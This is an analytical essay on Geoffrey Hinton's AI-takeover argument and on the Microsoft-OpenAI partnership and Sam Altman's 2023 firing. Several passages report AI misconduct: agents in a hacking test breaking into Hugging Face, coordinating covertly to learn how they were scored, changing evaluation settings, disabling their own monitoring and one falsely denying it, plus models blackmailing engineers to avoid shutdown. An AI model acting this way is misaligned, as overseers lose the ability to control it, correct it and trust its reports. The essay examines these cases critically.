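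Hinton also rejects the idea that a system made from people's writing can only repeat it. He told Rothman that your body is made from bits of other animals that you ate, but that it would be very misleading to describe you that way. He then produced a dead dragonfly and said that its larva had turned into soup, which had become a quite different animal. The larva stands for the training text and the dragonfly for the AI. The comparison shows that you can't tell what a thing is from what went into it, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 had become something different from its training text.

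Hinton thinks people should call a model's plausible falsehoods confabulations instead of hallucinations, because human memory works the same way. His example is John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew tapes of them existed. Dean mixed up who had said what, but he got the gist right. In Hinton's view, people rebuild a memory from their weights each time they recall it, and telling the truth is "just making it up correctly".

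Chiang and Hinton largely agree that a language model rebuilds what it has lost, but Chiang treats this as a defect in a copy and Hinton treats it as a normal feature of a mind. Hinton's comparison with Dean, who had been in the room for the conversations he recalled, doesn't excuse a model that invents the birthday of someone it has barely read about, because the model has no gist to get right.

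### Copies, subgoals and control

An AI that understands language isn't dangerous for that reason alone. Hinton's fear rests on a longer argument:

1. A digital network's knowledge is in its weights. These are numbers, so anyone who has them can run the same network on another computer, even after the first computer is gone.
2. Thousands of copies can each learn something different and then share it by updating one another's weights.
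3. People can't do this, because every brain has different wiring. They pass on knowledge slowly, through language, and the rest dies with them.
4. Digital minds may therefore become much more capable than human ones.
5. To be effective, an AI system must be able to create subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with the goal it was given.
6. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal.
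7. So a capable AI will tend to seek control, and people may be unable to stop one that is much smarter than they are.

The part about sharing is simple arithmetic. In a podcast interview that Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* describes, Hinton says that each copy works out how it would like to change its weights, and then all of them change by the average. If n copies start from the same weights w, and copy k wants to change them by Δwₖ, every copy ends up with

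w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

Developers already train large models across many chips in much this way, so there is little to dispute here.

Hinton's argument is weaker when he compares how well machines and brains learn. In 2023 he noted that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hamilton reported Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it could know more even if it learned less from each page.

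In his last years at Google, Hinton worked on an alternative to digital AI that he called "mortal computing". The weights would be physical properties of a particular chip, as they are in a brain, so nobody could copy them. Each machine would "have to go to school" and would lose its knowledge when someone took it apart, but it might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt. Hinton came to think, with regret, that digital machines might be more powerful.

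Hinton explained subgoals more fully in a radio interview with Rothman, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. To get back to the United States, you first have to get to an airport, so that becomes a subgoal. An AI could likewise adopt control as a subgoal without any lust for power, just as a chess program tries to win without having an ego. Hinton doesn't think keeping AI away from physical controls would help, because it could persuade people to pull the levers. He treats this as separate from the danger of bad actors, such as Vladimir Putin giving an autonomous weapon the goal of killing Ukrainians.

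The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version of the argument about control in 2008, before Hinton took an interest in it, and Nick Bostrom developed it. Its weak point is the step from "control would help" to "the system will seek control". Control of the airport would help you catch your plane, but you don't try to take it over, because that would be far more trouble than it's worth. Hinton answers that taking control becomes less trouble as the gap in intelligence grows. In an interview quoted in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), he said that an AI much smarter than people would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". That may be true of a superintelligence with a large goal, but it is much less obvious for an AI with a small task and a deadline.

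### LeCun and the ants

LeCun, a former collaborator of Hinton's, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told Rothman that he wasn't scared of AI and that it would be relatively easy to give these systems objectives that match ours. He said the wish to dominate has to do with testosterone, not intelligence.

Rothman responds by citing the spiders whose webs had spread over Hinton's windows, and ant colonies, which don't "want" anything but still cross rivers and kill their competitors in huge numbers. He concludes that either man could be right.

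The ants show that a system can expand without wanting to dominate, which is a good reply to the remark about testosterone. But ants behave this way because colonies that took territory left more descendants, and nobody has bred AI for conquest. Still, developers select AI for success at tasks, so training could reward taking control if that brings success.

Hinton and LeCun disagreed mainly about whether it is easy to give a machine the right objectives. LeCun was confident that it is, but his view is hard to assess because he was describing systems that nobody had built. He also thought the AI of 2023 was a long way from human abilities. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, and that no AI could match a cat jumping between pieces of furniture.

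### "I don't know"

Rothman asked why people don't just unplug AI. Hinton said it wasn't unreasonable to think we would be better off without it, as we might have been without fossil fuels. But he said people wouldn't give it up, because it is too useful and countries compete. He had declined to sign the pause letter for a similar reason. He told Rothman that China wouldn't stop for six months.

Hinton compared people's reactions to AI with their reactions to cancer. Everyone first thinks that we have to stop AI, he said, just as everyone first thinks of cutting out a cancer. He sees a choice between denial and stoicism, and thinks people have to recognise when cutting it out is a fantasy. But Hinton assumes that AI can't be stopped, which is what he needs to show. Unlike a tumour, AI advances because companies choose to train bigger models and governments let them. Competition makes it hard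 to stop, but countries have limited some dangerous technologies by treaty, and Hinton himself suggested in May 2023 that the Chemical Weapons Convention could be a model for rules on military AI.

When Rothman asked what we should do, Hinton said, "I don't know." He explained that with climate change, you at least know what a solution looks like.

### Hinton since 2023

In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The committee highlighted his work on the Boltzmann machine, the method he loved, rather than backpropagation, which worked better.

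Hinton has often given odds of disaster since then, and they vary. In a December 2024 BBC interview, he put the chance of catastrophe over the next three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* (2024). In 2025 he gave the same range for AI taking over but called it a "wild guess", Fortune reported. He was more confident that the true figure lay between 1% and 99%. In July 2025 he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

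In October 2026 the headline of Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) quoted Hinton as saying there was a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". A month later, in Kennedy's *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026), he saw "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate mankind.

Hinton's answers vary partly because the questions differ. AI could take over without killing everyone, and a catastrophe could leave most people alive. The last two answers are both about our destruction, but they are compatible if Hinton counts a one-in-a-hundred chance as significant, as most people would for the end of humanity. Even so, the numbers are more useful as a sign that he takes the risk seriously than as estimates for a calculation.

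Hinton no longer says he has no advice. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, that designers should build in guardrails, including empathy and submission to humans. Hinton has since said that we should want AI to care about us more than it cares about itself, and that almost nobody is funding work on how to do that.

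Mind Revolution objects that such care would lose to self-preservation, because an AI would reason its way to self-preservation, while care would only be a preference from training. This reverses Hinton's argument, which treats survival as a subgoal that matters to the AI only because it helps with some other goal. If that other goal were our well-being, the AI would have a reason to give up its own survival when the two conflicted. Giving it that goal reliably is the difficulty, and Hinton doesn't say how to do it.

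In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which had also published the pause letter, organised the statement. His objection about China applies here too, but the statement asked companies to hold off on something they hadn't built yet, which is easier to accept than an immediate halt to their current work.

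By autumn 2026 Hinton was arguing for regulation in some detail. In September he attended a closed briefing for US senators, where he liked a comparison between AI and medicines, which companies must show are safe before selling them. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises an October interview in which he said that governments might have only a year or two to prepare. He still thought AI couldn't be stopped. He also described using a GPT model to test a thirty-year-old research idea. The model designed and ran the experiment in minutes, work that would once have taken him about a week.

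Ma reported that Hinton compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, yet Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He seems to want both, and requiring companies to prove safety before release would probably slow them down whatever he calls it. Booth's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) reports that in November Hinton also warned of a large incident this year or next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

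LeCun has left Meta and started his own company. Wright finds him as optimistic as ever and says he argues that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, dark surprises, a position that was difficult to hold after July 2026.

### The July 2026 break-in

That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. California is suing the company over this incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

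Hinton cites the case to support his argument, and much of it fits. OpenAI had given the agents a task, and they adopted their own aim of finding out how they would be marked, because this would help them do well. To achieve it, they took access that nobody had given them. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents went further on 19 July, running commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changing the settings of evaluations. An agent that can alter its own test has gained a little control over the people testing it.

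This is better evidence than Hinton had before. In 2025 he pointed to models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, but researchers had invented those scenarios and deliberately left the models few other options. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack a real company.

This behaviour is still far from a wish to rule people. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to break into things, and wanting to know the marking scheme is a modest aim. If the 700 attackers were among the 1,200 on the message board, about 500 agents had the same chance and didn't take it. Hinton had said that AI systems would realise "very quickly" that control helps with everything, but either many of these agents didn't realise it or something held them back.

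The incident also complicates his point about copying. Hundreds of these agents managed to attack together even though they coordinated by posting messages, which is the slow, human way of sharing knowledge. This suggests that AI systems acting together can be dangerous even if they can't merge weights, so developers can't remove the danger just by keeping the weights separate.

On a milder reading, the agents were just too persistent at their assigned task. OpenAI suggested this kind of explanation for two later cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that the company said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence.

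That reading counts against the idea that the agents were malicious, but Hinton never said they would be. He argues that a system will seek control because it is persistent at the task it was given. The milder reading does suggest a more hopeful remedy, since developers might train agents to stop at a boundary without first making them care about people. The October cases make that remedy look less promising, because the instructions were routine and had nothing to do with hacking. One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

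## Charles Duhigg on Microsoft, OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders worried about the same danger as Geoffrey Hinton, but unlike Hinton in 2023, they thought they had a remedy. They gave the organisation's directors a duty to humanity and the power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back.

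Charles Duhigg had spent six months reporting on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft when Altman was fired. He told The New Yorker in an interview about the piece that someone inside Microsoft called him that Friday with the news, and that he rewrote the whole story in about ten days. *The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI* (December 2023) combines a long account of how Microsoft learned to sell AI with a shorter one of the crisis. The newsletter NextDraft recommended the article in an item titled *An Open(AI) Marriage*, telling readers that it wasn't about the firing.

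### The partnership

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It soon needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it added a for-profit company that outsiders could invest in. The nonprofit board governed that company under a charter that made humanity its "principal beneficiary", ahead of investors. Most of the directors had no financial stake. They could fire the chief executive and, if they thought the technology too dangerous, withhold it.

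Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By November 2023 it had put in a reported $13 billion and held about 49% of the for-profit company, with the right to use OpenAI's inventions in its own products, but it had no vote on the board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of Altman's firing less than twenty minutes before the public did. Duhigg writes that Nadella should surely have been consulted, since Microsoft owned nearly half the company. But the founders had chosen this structure so that investors would have no say in such decisions.

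Microsoft had other kinds of power. It hadn't yet handed over billions of dollars it had pledged, and it could afford to hire everyone at OpenAI.

### "You have to experiment in public"

Duhigg gives much of the credit for Microsoft's approach to Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Scott grew up poor in rural Virginia and wanted AI to help people who know what they want from a computer but can't program one. The first product was Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, released it in 2021 and chose the name because a pilot listens to a co-pilot but sometimes ignores the advice. Executives elsewhere in Microsoft objected that Copilot's errors would damage the company's reputation. GitHub's chief executive overruled them, and within a year the tool was bringing in more than $100 million annually.

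Microsoft then built Copilots for Word, Excel and its other office programs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duhigg describes the safety work in some detail:

1. A "red team" of experts tried to make the model misbehave, for example by asking it for a plan to rob a bank.
2. Hundreds of workers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. Training on hundreds of thousands of these choices moved the model towards the answers people preferred.
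3. Engineers wrote rules in plain English, and software attached them invisibly to each user's question, sometimes hundreds at a time. One rule allowed advice but not instructions for manipulating people.
4. Microsoft ran the model on hundreds of computers and had the copies try to provoke one another into saying something improper, over millions of exchanges. Engineers adjusted the rules after each lapse and started again.
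5. Large companies got the Copilots first, in spring 2023, and Microsoft widened access as it learned from them.

Scott argued for releasing imperfect software because "you have to experiment in public". When OpenAI's image generator kept producing pictures of empty shop shelves in response to requests about Covid-19, some Microsoft employees feared they would spread panic. Scott and a colleague released a version to a limited number of people, found that nobody seemed upset, and did not change it.

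This works well for mistakes that users notice and can easily fix. It works much less well when the harm is rare or falls on someone other than the user, because the user then has no reason to report it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises the whole practice of testing "in the wild" and quotes a Microsoft vice president defending it in February 2023.

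That month, Microsoft put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Duhigg reports that downloads of Bing rose eightfold and that Nadella made fun of Google. He leaves out the episode most people remember, in which the new Bing told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him, as Fortune (2023) recounted at the time. Duhigg does cover two much older embarrassments, the Clippy assistant and the Tay chatbot, and says Microsoft learned from them not to make AI seem like a person, but he doesn't test that claim against Sydney, the obvious case.

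In June 2023, five months before the crisis, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly with GPT-4 in Bing but that Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The two companies disagreed about pace more than Duhigg's account of a jointly "honed" protocol suggests.

### The test in India

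Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new Bing in India in 2022 without this approval. He added that the safety board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

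Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft later reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, Madhyamam reports. Its earlier statements had been easy to misread. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", but this left unclear what it had tested there in 2022.

In India, Microsoft had skipped the safeguard it had set up with OpenAI. This is the most damaging evidence against Duhigg's picture of Microsoft as the careful partner whose plans an erratic board nearly ruined.

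### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four, who fired Altman, were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton's; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University.

That autumn Altman had confronted Toner over a paper she had co-written, which seemed to criticise OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype". He then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared what he had said, some felt he had falsely told them that others supported her removal. They planned the firing in secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out.

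On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Nadella called D'Angelo, who said there had been no impropriety and wouldn't explain further. Microsoft's executives, some of whom wondered whether the dispute was about speed and safety, agreed on three plans:

- **Plan A:** support Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and now its interim chief executive, and try to get the board to explain or reverse its decision.
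- **Plan B:** use Microsoft's leverage, including the unpaid money, to restore Altman and replace directors.
- **Plan C:** hire Altman and his best colleagues, and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

Brockman resigned that day. On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance or anything to do with safety or money. The board still gave no examples, so Nadella began working with Murati to bring Altman back. Some directors offered to leave if they approved of their successors, and hinted that Altman could return as long as he was neither chief executive nor a director.

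On Sunday the board told Murati that it had found a new chief executive. That night Nadella invited Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab at Microsoft, and they accepted. Murati and her colleagues then sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless every director resigned and both men returned. Nearly every employee signed it within hours. On Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him, and OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation.

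Duhigg calls this a victory for Microsoft, which also gained a nonvoting board seat, giving it "greater influence without attracting regulatory scrutiny". A week after he published, Britain's competition authority began examining the partnership. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024.

### Did the staff choose Microsoft?

A Microsoft executive told Duhigg that OpenAI's people "were ready to choose Microsoft", and that this was a huge validation of Microsoft's approach. But a Business Insider headline that December read *OpenAI Employees Really, Really Did Not Want to Go Work for Microsoft*.

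The letter can't settle this, since people may sign a threat because they expect never to carry it out. The staff also had money at stake. In an investigation of Altman published in The New Yorker in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that the investment firm Thrive was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares worth millions. Thrive put the deal on hold after the firing and suggested that it would go through only if Altman returned. Some employees who hesitated to sign got calls from colleagues pleading with them to do so. The employees' loyalty to Altman may still have been sincere, but the letter is very poor evidence that they admired Microsoft's safety work.

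Nadella's testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that he actively sought to secure the company's staff, rather than simply being chosen by his partners. By 18 November, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a company to house the departing staff, California Insider reports. Nadella said he didn't want recruiters to hire them away. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. He called the board's conduct "amateur city".

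### Why the board fired him

Duhigg gives both sides, mostly through unnamed sources. A person familiar with the board's discussions said that Altman played directors off against one another by lying about what others thought, and had done so for years. A person familiar with Altman's view said that Altman had been "ham-fisted" about Toner but hadn't tried to manipulate anyone, and that some directors didn't understand how businesses work.

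Duhigg went further in his interview with the magazine, saying that board members "just disliked" Altman and felt manipulated, and that there had been no debate over safety. OpenAI's summary of an outside review, published in March 2024, partly supports him. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI also reported the findings that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, that the board acted within its broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

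Toner agrees that no new technology had frightened the board, but PYMNTS reported her saying that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes an interview in which she says that he withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. They were already seriously discussing whether to fire him when the dispute over her paper made matters worse, so the dispute was hardly the whole cause.

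That makes Duhigg's "no debate over safety" too simple. The directors may not have objected to any particular product but still believed that Altman wouldn't tell them if one were dangerous. Duhigg's own article quotes someone aware of their thinking who says nobody can carry out the mission "if they can't hold the C.E.O. accountable".

Later reporting supplies the examples that the board withheld in 2023. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman gave the board assurances about the joint safety board in the winter of 2022. In Farrow and Marantz's account of the meeting, Altman said that the safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones. As McCauley left, an employee asked whether she knew about the "breach"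 in India, which Altman hadn't mentioned during hours of briefing.

Farrow and Marantz also read the memos that Sutskever sent to three other directors, which drew on some seventy pages of messages and personnel documents. A list of Altman's alleged habits begins with "Lying". In one case, Altman apparently told Murati that a new model didn't need safety approval and cited the company's top lawyer, who wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative said the matter was "not a big deal". In these memos and in notes kept by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, Farrow and Marantz found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" rather than a single decisive offence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) highlighted that phrase. Altman disputes or doesn't recall much of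 this, and attributes the criticism to his being too eager to avoid conflict.

The board may have explained so little partly because an accumulation of incidents is hard to explain in a press release. But it had months of examples to choose from, and by keeping quiet it gave employees no reason to accept losing a leader they liked and, for many of them, a large payout.

### What Duhigg missed about Murati

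Duhigg had interviewed Murati over the summer, and she is one of the heroes of his article. He writes that the directors told her about the firing the evening before and mistook her promise to keep quiet for support. Farrow and Marantz report that she had given Sutskever material for his memos. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes both Murati and Sutskever taking complaints about Altman to the board. Murati told The New Yorker in 2026 that the board had asked for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate.

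So the directors had more reason to count on her than Duhigg's readers could know. Her evidence also shows that two of the company's most senior technical people had complained about its chief executive. That makes the dispute different from the one Duhigg describes, in which directors from universities and nonprofits were put off by traits common among technology executives.

It would be unfair to expect all this from ten days' work, and Duhigg had no obvious way to get the memos, which Sutskever had sent as disappearing messages. But his access to Microsoft skewed the article. He describes the company's video call and its plans in detail, while Toner is the only one of the four directors he quotes by name on the crisis, in a single sentence. He also writes in his own voice that the board "decided to go rogue", though it had used a power that its rules gave it, and WilmerHale later found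 that it had acted within its discretion.

### The investigation and the trial

An ally of one departing director told Duhigg that the new board would consist of people "who can stand up to" Altman. Messages that Farrow and Marantz obtained make this look optimistic. During the crisis, Altman texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation. OpenAI ended up with this board. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2023) announced.

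The investigators briefed Taylor and Summers orally instead of writing a report, and OpenAI published about 800 words. Six people close to the inquiry told The New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency, while Taylor called it thorough and independent. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale weighed the complaints about honesty, or whether "did not mandate removal" means that the complaints were false or only that they didn't require the board to remove Altman. He regained his seat on the board the day OpenAI announced the result.

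Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, told Duhigg that "the board was literally doing its job" and that Altman's return would make employees afraid to speak out. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known and was embarrassed. The agreements support Mitchell's worry, but some predate the firing, so the pressure on staff to keep quiet can't have begun with the crisis.

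Many of these people testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty in their testimony. Altman called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

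Sutskever's testimony helps explain why he joined the revolt against his own decision. In a deposition, he said he had felt that OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman didn't return. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that at the trial he said OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure" and put his stake in the company at about $7 billion. His fear that the company would collapse gave him a reason to undo the firing even if every complaint in his memos was true.

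On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The BBC's *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long* reports that she also dismissed the claims that Microsoft had helped OpenAI do wrong. Musk told his followers that he would appeal, according to PBS. The verdict didn't address whether Altman deserved to be fired.

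### Who controls OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Pritchard (2026) notes in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that only the Foundation appoints the company's board. Microsoft's share was worth about $135 billion at the time, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). Later fundraising may have diluted both stakes.

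The nonprofit still formally has final authority, but Taylor chairs both boards, and Farrow and Marantz found that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The people who are supposed to accept a fall in the company's value for humanity's sake are therefore nearly the same people who would have to answer for it. Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", which is close to Chiang's claim that shareholders' interests prevail.

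Duhigg said after the crisis that OpenAI was lucky to have Microsoft, and not the other way round. Each company now depends heavily on the other. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. The headline of Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, gives a higher share because it counts only AI revenue.

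Relations between Microsoft and OpenAI are now worse than they were in Duhigg's article. OpenAI has made a $50 billion deal with Amazon that Microsoft executives think could conflict with Microsoft's own OpenAI contract, and one of them told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had "reneged on agreements". OpenAI says the deal breaks no promises. If the Foundation's directors wanted to dismiss Altman, Microsoft might be more sympathetic than it was in 2023, but the directors would have to explain themselves to employees and investors who now have far more to lose.
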